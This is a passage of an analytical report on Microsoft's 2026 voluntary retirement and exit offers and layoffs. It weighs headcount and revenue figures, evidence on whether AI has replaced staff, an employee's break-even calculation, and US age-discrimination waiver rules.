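This is good evidence that cost control protects Microsoft's profits while it builds data centres, but weaker evidence about the 2026 buyouts, because the people who took them and most of those laid off in July were still on the payroll throughout FY26. Slower hiring probably mattered more. If headcount had grown by 5% in FY26 instead of falling by 2%, Microsoft would have ended the year with about 16,000 more employees. At $300,000 each, they would cost $4.9 billion a year, more than all three rounds of departures are likely to save.

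The departures should matter more in FY27. Hood forecast in July that the full-year operating margin would fall by less than one percentage point. The retirement offer and the July layoffs should save about $2 billion that year, after allowing for the notice period of at least 60 days. If revenue grows by 18% again, those savings would add about half a percentage point to the margin. Without them, Hood might have had to forecast a fall of more than one point.

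Job cuts can also influence investors by showing that managers are willing to control costs. Barclays analysts read the May 2025 layoffs this way, according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Breaks Silence On Layoffs*. The buyout offer is a poor signal of cost control because Microsoft openly said it expected few people to accept.

### What moved the share price

Microsoft's shares fell by about 23% in the first half of 2026, so its managers had reason to worry about investors when they made the retirement offer and planned the July layoffs. On the April earnings call, Mark Moerdler of Bernstein Research told Hood that investors were "a bit nervous" because capital expenditure was growing so much faster than revenue. He asked when the spending would pay off and whether margins would stay healthy.

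But investors were worried about more than the cost of data centres. SiliconANGLE reported that software shares in general had suffered from fears that AI agents would disrupt the industry. Deutsche Bank analysts were also concerned about how much Microsoft depended on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Cutting the payroll would do little about either problem.

Microsoft's shares began to recover when it reported results on 29 July. They were down 19% for the year that day, while the S&P 500 was up about 7%, and then rose 9% in after-hours trading. Azure's revenue had grown 43%, above the 40% analysts expected. SiliconANGLE also thought investors were relieved that Microsoft, unlike some rivals, had not raised its spending plans. Investors had known about the layoffs for three weeks by then, so the layoffs are unlikely to explain the jump.

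The Information put the later rise at 29% and attributed it to Microsoft's ability to keep generating cash. The shares had reached a record high by the time of the exit offer in October, and two days after the offer Microsoft reported an operating margin of 50%. Pressure from a falling share price could help explain the spring and summer decisions, but it can't explain the October offer.

Investors may still have had some influence in October, because a record margin is hard to maintain. Thill asked about this just after Hood forecast that margins in the December quarter would be slightly lower than a year earlier. Hood also expected capital expenditure to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Microsoft therefore had a reason to keep payroll costs down even when its profits and share price were high, although the offer would save almost nothing before July 2027.

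## Whether AI has taken over the work

Microsoft employed 5,000 (about 2%) fewer people in June 2026 than a year earlier, while its revenue grew by 18%. AI has changed how its programmers work and has probably made its customer support cheaper. It is much harder to tell whether Microsoft now needs fewer people as a result, because the company publishes almost nothing about what its teams produce. The figures it does publish fit a change in the kinds of people it employs better than they fit large-scale replacement by software.

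### Headcount since 2019

Each Microsoft annual report breaks down the number of full-time employees by function. The table compares the figures for June 2019, June 2025 and June 2026. Total headcount had already reached 228,000 in June 2024.

| | June 2019 | June 2025 | June 2026 | Change in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 47,000 | 89,000 | 89,000 | None |
| Product research and development | 47,000 | 80,000 | 77,000 | −3,000 |
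| Sales and marketing | 38,000 | 44,000 | 43,000 | −1,000 |
| General and administration | 12,000 | 15,000 | 14,000 | −1,000 |
| **Total** | **144,000** | **228,000** | **223,000** | **−5,000** |

Microsoft added 84,000 jobs between 2019 and 2025, 75,000 of them in operations and product development. Some of these jobs came from buying companies, including Nuance and Activision Blizzard, rather than from hiring.

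Product development then lost 3,000 people in a year, or 60% of the total fall, although it employs only about a third of the staff. Its staff write software, which AI does well, so this is the best evidence in the annual reports that AI is shrinking teams. But the numbers are rounded to the nearest thousand, so the true fall could be anything from just over 2,000 to just under 4,000. The July 2025 layoffs also hit Xbox, whose game developers presumably count as product development staff.

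Microsoft's research and development spending rose by 9% while the number of product development employees fell, so spending per employee rose from about $406,000 in FY25 to $462,000 in FY26. Replacing programmers with computing would produce this pattern, but Microsoft also attributes the higher spending to AI talent and to write-downs at Xbox.

The operations figure is the hardest to interpret. It includes product support, where AI should be able to handle many routine questions, yet it did not fall. It also includes the people who run data centres, and Nadella said on the July earnings call that Microsoft added 88 data centres in FY26. A rise in data centre staff could therefore be hiding a fall in support staff.

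### How much hiring went on during the layoffs

Microsoft's headcount fell by only 5,000 in FY26, although the July 2025 layoffs alone cut about 9,000 jobs. The company must therefore have hired about 4,000 more people than it lost through resignations, retirements and the like.

Microsoft hired many more than 4,000 people in total, because some employees leave every year. Microsoft does not publish its normal rate of departures. If it was 5%, about 11,000 people left in addition to those laid off, and Microsoft hired about 15,000. At 8%, it would have hired about 22,000. Either hiring figure could be several thousand too low if many of the people laid off in May 2025 were still on the payroll at the end of June.

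The total of about 20,000 layoffs that Phillips gave John seems to include the 4,800 jobs cut in July 2026, but the June headcount still includes the people who held those jobs. Excluding those cuts, Microsoft announced a little over 15,000 layoffs in two years, and its headcount fell by 5,000. Phillips's point about hiring still holds, since new hires offset about two-thirds of the cuts.

Microsoft hired thousands of people, which is good evidence for the reallocation reading. If AI had left the company with too many people in general, the cheapest response would have been to stop hiring and let resignations shrink the workforce, since that requires no severance.

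A steady headcount doesn't rule out automation in particular jobs. If Microsoft laid off 1,000 programmers because AI could do their work, then hired 1,000 data centre technicians, AI would have replaced workers and jobs would have shifted to data centres, but total headcount would be unchanged. The annual reports wouldn't show whether Microsoft cut the programmers because of AI or because their product had stopped selling.

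Microsoft's headcount figures cast doubt on the idea that it is moving the work to cheaper countries. US headcount fell by 4,000 in FY26 and headcount elsewhere fell by 1,000, which left the US share of the workforce almost unchanged at 54%. The share was 59% in 2019, but nearly all of the shift abroad came before FY26.

### Revenue per employee

Microsoft's revenue per employee rose 20% in FY26, from $1.24 million to $1.49 million. Revenue grew from $281.7 billion to $331.8 billion, while the number of employees fell from 228,000 to 223,000. People who think AI is doing more of the work often cite the rise in revenue per employee.

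Millward, citing KeyBanc, reported a bigger jump in revenue per employee, from $1.1 million to $1.5 million. The later figure is right, but the earlier one matches the annual report for FY24 rather than FY25. Revenue in FY24 was $245.1 billion, or $1.08 million per employee. The bank or the reporter probably went back two years instead of one by mistake, which turns a rise of 20% into one of 36%.

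Most of the increase in revenue per employee came from higher revenue, not from having fewer staff. If Microsoft had kept all 228,000 employees and still brought in $331.8 billion, revenue per employee would have been $1.46 million. The smaller workforce therefore accounts for about $33,000 of the $252,000 rise.

Revenue per employee can rise without anyone working faster. For example, a company with 100 employees and annual revenue of $100 million might open a data centre that brings in another $20 million a year, and hire two people to run it. Its revenue per employee would rise from $1 million to about $1.18 million, even though the original 100 employees were doing exactly what they did before.

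Much of Microsoft's growth is of this kind. The segment that includes Azure brought in $31.5 billion of the $50.1 billion increase in FY26, and the cost of delivering its services rose by 44%, largely because of AI infrastructure. Customers also paid more per user because of higher prices and more expensive products. Revenue from the cloud version of Microsoft 365 for businesses grew by 17%, while the number of users grew by only 6%.

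Gross margin per employee is a slightly better measure because it subtracts the cost of running the data centres. It rose by 19%, from about $850,000 to $1.01 million, so the growth did not come only from passing on the cost of servers. But it also rises when Microsoft raises its prices or sells more AI products to customers, even if the company isn't using AI to replace its own employees.

Hood said that in the September quarter, engineers had found underused processors in Microsoft's data centres that the company could then rent to customers (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*). This added revenue without new machines, and it took skilled engineering.

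The timing of the rise is more suggestive of a link to AI. Revenue per employee was about $870,000 in FY19 and had barely changed by FY22. The two-thirds increase that Azhar noted came in the years when generative AI arrived. But Microsoft's pandemic hiring had also ended by then, and revenue per employee would have recovered anyway as sales caught up with the larger staff.

### Evidence of automation inside Microsoft

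Microsoft executives have given a few figures for the share of code that AI writes. In April 2025, Nadella said at a public event with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. That July, Bloomberg reported that Judson Althoff, then chief commercial officer, had told staff that AI was generating 35% of the code for new products.

Neither man explained how Microsoft measured the share of code written by AI, and that share doesn't show how much of a programmer's work AI does. Programmers also decide what to build, test it, review colleagues' changes and fix faults. If a programmer spends a third of her week writing code and AI writes 30% of it, that frees at most a tenth of her week, and she has to use some of that time to check what the AI wrote.

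Both figures are also more than a year old, and the true share is almost certainly higher now. *Microsoft engineer claims 'typing code is absolutely over'* (Hale, 2026) reports one employee's opinion that programmers no longer need to write code by hand. Nadella has described a similar change. According to *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella* (Constantin, 2026), he said that the IDE, the program in which developers traditionally write and test code, had faded within six months of the arrival of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Nadella also discussed the exit offers and a slowdown in junior hiring.

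Some of the most striking statistics cover everyone who uses GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rather than just Microsoft's staff. In July Nadella told investors that one in three pull requests on GitHub involved an agent. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone normally reviews before it takes effect. By October agents were opening more than a third of pull requests, six times as many as six months earlier. GitHub had 225 million users in July, and Microsoft's programmers are a tiny fraction of them. The statistics also include any pull requests that reviewers reject.

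The best measurement of productivity at Microsoft comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third company. Each company gave an AI coding assistant to a randomly chosen group, who completed about 26% more tasks than developers who did not yet have it. The margin of error was wide, from roughly 6% to 46%. Some of the researchers worked at Microsoft. The assistant was an early one that mainly suggested the next few lines of code, so today's agents may well have a larger effect.

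A 26% gain would let Microsoft produce the same amount of software with about a fifth fewer developers. Across all 80,000 people in product development, that would have been a cut of more than 16,000, but the number fell by only about 3,000 in FY26. Not everyone in product development writes code, and completing more tasks does not always mean finishing more products. Even so, the gap suggests that Microsoft has used most of any time it saved to build more software.

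Microsoft has put a dollar value on automation in customer support. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that, according to Althoff, AI had saved more than $500 million in call centres in the previous year. The number of jobs this represents depends on who held them. The sum would pay for about 1,700 experienced US employees at $300,000 each, or 10,000 call centre workers at $50,000 each. Large companies often hire outside firms to answer customers' calls, and those firms' employees do not count towards Microsoft's headcount. AI could therefore have replaced thousands of people who worked on Microsoft's behalf without reducing the company's own staff.

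Microsoft has published no figures on whether its teams have become smaller. If teams have shrunk, it matters whether they still do their work as well, and there is a hint from sales that they may not. In October, Hood reported "weaker sales execution" in some of the company's older Microsoft 365 subscriptions in the September quarter, which began with the layoffs in the commercial business. She did not blame the layoffs, and said the company was still working out how to sell the older products alongside the newer AI ones. But if software had taken over the work of the people who left, sales should not have suffered.

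The layoffs themselves are mixed evidence. Bloomberg found that software engineers held more than 40% of the roughly 2,000 jobs Microsoft cut in Washington state in May 2025. Engineers probably make up a similar share of the staff there, since the company develops many of its products at its headquarters near Seattle, so the figure may not be the sign of AI replacing programmers that many readers took it for.

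### The teams in the October offer

Most of the 60,000 people eligible for the exit offer must work on product teams. Finance and human resources took part, but Microsoft has only 14,000 general and administrative staff worldwide, including lawyers and others. That leaves at least 46,000 eligible people elsewhere, mainly in groups such as Windows, Xbox and Copilot. The offer therefore went mostly to people who build software, as one would expect if AI had reduced the need for them.

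Microsoft left the security teams off the list, though their programmers use much the same tools as programmers in Windows, and AI can write code for both. If automation had determined the list, Microsoft would have had little reason to treat the two groups differently.

Demand explains this difference better. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences and devices fell by 22% in the September quarter, and Hood expected it to fall by around 35% in the next. Xbox revenue fell by 2%, after falling by 7% in FY26. Security is a growing worry for customers, who need to protect themselves from AI agents as well as from people. Copilot remains an exception, as do finance and human resources, which sell nothing. AI may have played a larger part in those two departments.

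Microsoft's spending has moved in the same direction. In the September quarter, operating expenses fell 3% in the segment that contains Windows and Xbox and rose 10% in the one that contains Azure and Copilot.

The low expected uptake is also hard to reconcile with widespread automation. If 5% of the 46,000 accepted, 2,300 people would leave. A company that believed AI had made a tenth of its developers unnecessary would want several times as many to leave, and would probably offer them more than standard severance.

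### Labour-market studies from 2026

Research on the wider economy has mostly found effects on young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in an August 2026 paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. A job is exposed if AI can do many of its tasks, as in programming and customer service. The result does not show a general loss of jobs.

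The same three economists introduced their approach in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of American workers, to compare employment in more and less exposed occupations within each age group. At the time, they estimated a 13% relative fall in employment for the youngest workers in the more exposed occupations, after accounting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The result remained when they left out technology companies, so the end of that industry's pandemic hiring boom can't fully explain it.

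The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI*, found something similar but milder. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but the bank found no discernible fall in total employment. These results are consistent because employers can hire fewer beginners for some time before headcount noticeably falls.

A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A weak economy would produce that pattern, because employers usually cut back on beginners first. The Canadian finding does not directly contradict the American one, since young people could be struggling in all occupations and still be worse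 off in those exposed to AI.

None of these results applies easily to Microsoft's retirement offer, which went only to people past 40. The American research found that experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI had kept their jobs. If Microsoft had followed that pattern, it would have hired fewer graduates and kept its experienced staff, but in the spring it paid experienced staff to leave.

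The studies are more relevant to hiring. Nadella's comments on junior hiring suggest he cares about the subject, but Microsoft does not publish the age or grade of the people it recruits. Like the American employers in these studies, it could be hiring fewer beginners without laying anyone off. In that case, AI's main effect on employment at Microsoft would be on people it never hired, and would not show up in the buyouts or layoffs.

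### Evidence that would settle the question

The most convincing evidence would come from comparing similar teams inside Microsoft. If some teams received powerful coding agents several months before others, the company could check whether those teams later needed fewer people to produce the same work. Microsoft ran a similar experiment with the older coding assistant, but measured completed tasks rather than team size.

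A comparison like this would have to include contractors and outside firms. Otherwise a team that had passed work to a supplier would appear to have automated that work. The comparison would also need a measure of quality, such as the number of faults customers report, because a team can keep up its output for a while by taking less care.

Microsoft has not disclosed a breakdown of the July layoffs by occupation. Even without an experiment, one would help show whether AI has taken over the work, especially if it showed which tasks had stopped, which had moved to other employees and which were now done by software. A similar breakdown of the buyouts could show whether managers had left programmers' jobs empty more often than, say, product managers' jobs.

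Microsoft's next annual report, due in the summer of 2027, is the only new evidence that outsiders will get on a predictable date. It should again show how many people work in product development, which was 77,000 in June 2026. Even if everyone who took the retirement offer, everyone Xbox lays off and the 3,000 people who might accept the exit offer all worked there, their departure would reduce the number only to about 68,000. A figure below that would mean that Microsoft had also stopped replacing many of the developers who resigned. If it was still releasing as much software by then, without more help from contractors, automation would be a much more likely explanation than it is now.

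## Who leaves when leaving is voluntary

Under its terms, Microsoft's retirement offer was worth most to people who planned to retire soon or could quickly get another job. The company has not published the ages, grades or performance ratings of those who accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether they were the people it would have chosen to cut. Economists have studied how people responded to similar offers elsewhere.

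### Why an employer might choose a buyout

Managers choose who leaves in a layoff, and any of those choices can lead to a lawsuit. Employees who take a buyout decide for themselves and usually sign away their legal claims in return for the money. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking Workforce Reductions* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, gives two further legal reasons to prefer volunteers. The first is that voluntary departures generally do not count as layoffs under the WARN Act, the US law that requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. The second is that a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law, had recently said the agency was watching layoffs for signs of age bias. The firm sells advice on buyouts, but both points are easy to check.

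Microsoft can save money when an employee leaves voluntarily because it avoids the notice period. The hypothetical engineer who earns $4,000 a week would cost about $34,000 over 60 days of notice, and laid-off employees often do no work in that time, according to Avier Advisors. But a volunteer's year of paid health cover cost $11,400 more than the six months that laid-off staff received. At 52, she would therefore have cost Microsoft about $23,000 less as a volunteer than if she had been laid off. That saving disappears if Microsoft deducts notice pay from severance, which Avier's description of past layoffs seems to imply.

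Employers also hope buyouts will harm morale less than layoffs do. UC Today's *Microsoft Offers First-Ever Voluntary Buyout to Employees* (2026) lists limiting that harm and protecting the company's reputation among the programme's aims. Any such benefit was probably short-lived at Microsoft, since the July layoffs came only five days after the volunteers left.

An employer that offers a voluntary exit gives up much of its control over who goes. It can still decide who is eligible, as Microsoft did by grade and pay plan in the spring and by team in October. Some divisions, including Cloud + AI and the legal affairs department, participated only partially, according to *Microsoft offers voluntary exit program to employees in 4 countries* (Aydogan, 2026). Morgan Lewis notes that an employer can also cap the number of volunteers or reserve the right to turn some down, as long as it tells staff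 at the start. The published terms of Microsoft's retirement offer mention neither.

Google tried to persuade strong performers to stay when it offered buyouts to some of its US teams in 2025. Nick Fox, a senior vice president, wrote that he "really (really!)" hoped people who were performing well and excited about their work would stay, Munis reported. He recommended the offer to those who were struggling to meet expectations, but his best engineers could also take it.

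### The employee's choice

An employee gains by accepting if the package, plus the value of her life after Microsoft, is worth more than staying. The value of staying depends on her salary, her future stock and the risk that Microsoft lays her off later. As a formula, she should accept if

*P* + *V* > (1 − *q*) × *K* + *q* × *D*

Here *P* is the package and *V* is the value of what she does next. She receives *K* if she stays and keeps her job, or *D* if she stays and is laid off, and *q* is the chance of that layoff.

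Two hypothetical engineers are both 52 and on the terms used earlier: Level 64, 18 years of service, a salary of $208,000 and 400 unvested shares worth $160,000. One has an offer for a job that starts immediately, with the same salary but no stock. The other expects to spend a year looking for a job like that.

The table compares their next two years, setting aside the risk of a layoff for now. It assumes that all 400 shares would vest within two years if they stayed. It leaves out health cover because both engineers would have it from either Microsoft or a new employer. It also leaves out bonuses and new stock awards, which would make staying more attractive.

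| | With a job offer | Without a job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from the package | $144,000 | $144,000 |
| Stock that vests after leaving | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Salary from a new job | $416,000 | $208,000 |
| **Total if she leaves** | **$600,000** | **$392,000** |
| Salary from Microsoft | $416,000 | $416,000 |
| Stock that vests if she stays | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| **Total if she stays** | **$576,000** | **$576,000** |
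| **Gain or loss from leaving** | **+$24,000** | **−$184,000** |

An engineer with a job offer should leave. One without an offer should stay, because they would come out ahead only by finding an equally good job within six weeks.

A company that offers a buyout can lose able people first, because they are the most likely to have offers from other companies. Moran told Munis that employees can use the waiting period to look for a job before they decide. Microsoft's staff had more than nine weeks, from the announcement on 23 April until the last day to withdraw on 29 June.

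However, strong performers also tend to hold more unvested stock, which gives them a reason to stay. If the first engineer had 800 unvested shares instead of 400, vesting on the same schedule, leaving would cost her $96,000 unless her new employer made up the loss. So it is unclear whether the best engineers were more likely than average ones to accept.

The risk of a layoff has little effect on the second engineer's decision. If she turns down the retirement offer and Microsoft lays her off soon afterwards on the July terms, she gets the same cash and stock as a volunteer but has to pay for six months of health cover herself. That leaves her with $380,600 instead of $392,000. On these figures, she should accept only if she thinks the chance of a layoff is at least 94%.

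She would lose more if she were fired without severance, for example for poor performance. She would have only $185,200 after two years, so a 47% chance of being fired would be enough to make the buyout worthwhile. Moran listed underperformers who fear being fired among the people a buyout attracts. The same offer can therefore appeal to both a company's most employable people and those least secure in their jobs.

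### People close to retirement

Someone about to retire doesn't need another job. The engineer's cash payment equals 36 weeks' salary, so if she already planned to retire within 36 weeks, she could leave immediately with at least as much money and not have to work those weeks.

Many people who met the Rule of 70 must have been in a similar position. But the rule also covered people in their late forties, who were nearly two decades away from Medicare. For them, the offer was more like ordinary severance than a retirement package.

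If the engineer without a job offer were 54, the stock terms would let her keep all 400 shares, and leaving would cost her $64,000 over two years instead of $184,000. Accepting would then be justified if her chance of being laid off were at least 33%, assuming Microsoft did not give laid-off employees the same stock terms.

### Research on early-retirement offers

In *Efficient Windows and Labor Force Reduction* (1990), the economists Robin Lumsdaine, James Stock and David Wise studied a temporary retirement bonus at a large US company. They used employees' retirement decisions from before the bonus to estimate a model in which people compare retiring now with retiring at the best later date. They then predicted how employees would respond to the bonus. The bonus sharply increased retirements, and the model predicted the increase well.

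That company had a traditional pension, which gave employees strong reasons to delay retirement until particular ages. Microsoft's 55 and 15 rule creates a similar incentive with stock, so the model should predict its older employees' decisions reasonably well. It is less useful for a 48-year-old programmer who would go straight to a competitor, because her choice depends mainly on the job market.

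In *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement* (2014), Maria Fitzpatrick and Michael Lovenheim studied an Illinois programme from the early 1990s that let teachers retire early on better pension terms. Many of the most experienced teachers accepted. The researchers compared test scores before and after the programme in schools that had many experienced teachers and in schools that had few. Scores did not fall where more teachers were likely to retire, and they probably rose, especially in schools with poorer pupils.

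This is good evidence that an organisation can lose many veterans without doing worse. One possible reason is that the teachers who chose to retire were less committed to the job than those who stayed.

The result is harder to apply to software. A school has to replace a teacher who leaves, and the new teacher can follow much the same curriculum. Microsoft may not replace a programmer who leaves, and she may be the only person who knows why an old system works as it does. Test scores also measure a teacher's results within a year, while a badly maintained program can run for years before it fails.

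### Whether Microsoft lost experience it needed

UC Today warned Microsoft's customers that voluntary exits tend to attract long-serving account managers and technical specialists, and advised them to check who would look after their accounts. It gave no evidence that such people were leaving. Microsoft had excluded employees on sales incentive plans from the retirement offer, so many account managers probably couldn't take it, and the warning is more plausible for technical specialists.

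Only about 2% of Microsoft's US staff took the retirement offer, so a general shortage of experience is unlikely. The risk is greater in individual teams. If only two people understand an old billing system and both volunteer to leave, their team has a serious problem even though the company has plenty of veterans.

The timetable left little time to hand over work. Managers had about three weeks between the deadline for volunteering and the last working day, but volunteers could change their minds until two days before they left. The exit offer gives managers more certainty because, according to Avier's dates, US employees can withdraw only until 16 December, about two weeks before they leave, although those weeks include Christmas.

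Nothing Microsoft has published shows that the retirements did any damage. Hood reported weaker sales execution in the September quarter, but the retirement offer is an unlikely cause because it excluded staff on sales incentives. Better evidence of damage would be if outages rose or repairs slowed more in products that lost many veterans than in products that lost few. Microsoft would also have reason to worry if it had to bring many of the volunteers back as contractors.

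### Why US law allows retirement offers

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 forbids employers to dismiss people aged 40 or over, or treat them worse, because of their age. But the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor § 623* allows "a voluntary early retirement incentive plan" that is consistent with the Act's purposes. If an employee sues, the employer must prove that its plan qualifies. Congress added this exception in 1990 through *Public Law 101-433*, the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act.

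Only people over 40 could meet the Rule of 70, but that does not make the offer illegal, because Microsoft was giving older employees an extra option and they could choose to keep their jobs. Younger employees had no claim under the Act either. In *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not stop an employer from favouring older workers over younger ones, even if both are over 40.

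Advisers differ on how openly an employer should use age in a buyout offer. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Early Retirement* recommends basing the offer on length of service or other neutral criteria instead of age. Morgan Lewis recommends combining age and service, as Microsoft did, rather than using age alone.

An offer that becomes less generous with age is riskier. AARP, the largest US organisation for older people, warns in its policy statement *Discrimination in Employee Benefits and Early Retirement Incentives* that employers could use such terms to pressure people into retiring early. Microsoft's cash payment did not fall with age, but the extended health cover became less valuable because it ended when someone became eligible for Medicare. A 2007 federal rule lets employers end retiree health benefits at that point, and it probably covers Microsoft's offer.

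### The waiver, and whether staff had 30 days or 45

Volunteers had to sign a release, or waiver, of legal claims against Microsoft. The EEOC's *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements* sets out what a waiver of age claims must include when an employer makes an offer to a group:

- It must be in plain language and mention the Age Discrimination in Employment Act by name.
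- It must advise employees in writing to consult a lawyer.
- Employees must have at least 45 days to consider it. They may sign sooner if they wish, as long as the employer doesn't pressure them to.
- They must have seven days after signing to change their minds, and neither side can shorten this period.
- It must give them something of value that they were not already owed, and it can't cover claims that arise after they sign.
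- The employer must explain the eligibility rules and time limits, and list the job titles and ages of the people in the relevant group who are eligible and those who are not.

If the employer breaks any of these rules, the waiver of age claims is invalid. The employee can then sue for age discrimination without first returning the money, although a court may subtract it from any damages she wins. Even a valid waiver does not stop her from filing a complaint with the EEOC.

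News reports said that Microsoft's staff had 30 days to decide, which looks like a breach of the 45-day rule. Avier's fuller timetable shows that it probably wasn't:

| Date | Step | Days since the terms came out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Employees receive the terms | 0 |
| 8 June | Last day to choose to take part | 32 |
| 22 June | Last day to sign the release | 46 |
| 29 June | Last day to withdraw after signing | 53 |

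Employees had 30 days to choose whether to take part, but 46 days to decide whether to sign away their legal claims and seven more to withdraw. The 46-day and seven-day periods both meet the legal minimum. An employee could opt in on 8 June and keep considering the release for another two weeks. The arrangement would be open to challenge if opting in committed her to leaving even without signing the release, but no such commitment is known.

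The release's wording is not public, but it almost certainly named the age discrimination law. If it hadn't, it would not have protected Microsoft from age claims, and Microsoft would have had little reason to allow 46 days. Microsoft's 2018 separation agreement with a salesman, Earl Gobin, named the law, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2021).

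Gobin later sued for discrimination and retaliation, mainly over his race, religion and national origin. He said Microsoft had threatened to fire him for insubordination if he did not settle. The judge dismissed the case and held that the agreement would stand even if this was true, partly because Gobin had 21 days to consider it and seven to withdraw. The 45-day rule did not apply because this was an individual settlement, but the case shows that a court can uphold a waiver despite considerable alleged pressure if the employee had time to think.

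### How voluntary the offers were

Employees can feel forced to accept an offer that the law considers voluntary. The EEOC describes a case in which a woman said she had no real choice but to sign a waiver, because she was about to lose her job and her family depended on her income. The court held that this was not duress.

Morgan Lewis advises that employers may tell employees that a later layoff could come with worse terms, but must not suggest that a particular person will be chosen if she declines the buyout. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *Voluntary retirement incentives vs. age discrimination* (2026), written by an employment lawyer, describes two main dangers for Microsoft. Managers might steer older employees towards leaving, and employees who decline might be sidelined or chosen first in the next layoff.

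Microsoft's staff knew in the spring that layoffs were possible. On 29 April, eight days before eligible employees saw the buyout terms, Hood told investors that headcount would fall. The warning was clearer in October because Coleman had already written that other parts of the business would need similar changes.

Most people, however, were under little financial pressure to accept, because the July severance was nearly as good as the retirement package. The 54-year-old engineer, who risked losing $120,000 of stock, was under much more pressure than the 52-year-old. The exit offer matches standard severance, so it puts even less pressure on employees unless they expect Microsoft to reduce its severance. Most people turned down the spring offer, which also suggests that they felt free to do so.

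Microsoft says both programmes give employees more control over their careers. Millward reported that Coleman described the exit offer as creating "more ways for employees to shape their next chapter". That is partly fair, since someone who wanted to leave is better off with a package than without one. But the offer does not help an employee who wants to stay and fears that refusing it will count against her.

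There is no public evidence that Microsoft punished anyone for refusing a buyout. In a separate dispute, a 58-year-old executive has sued the company, alleging that it fired him weeks after he complained of age bias (Romero, 2026, *Microsoft fires 58-year-old exec weeks after his age bias complaint, suit alleges*). Nothing known about the case links it to either buyout.

Comparing layoff rates could show whether refusing the retirement offer was risky. About 6,000 eligible employees turned it down. If Microsoft had laid them off in July at the company-wide rate of 2.1%, about 125 would have lost their jobs. A much higher number would suggest that refusing was risky but wouldn't prove it, because the employees' teams and grades might explain the difference. Microsoft has not published the number. However, if it wants laid-off US employees over 40 to waive age discrimination claims, it has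 to give them a list of the ages and job titles of those chosen and not chosen for layoffs in their part of the company. These lists may help the employees' lawyers spot a pattern that outsiders can't see.
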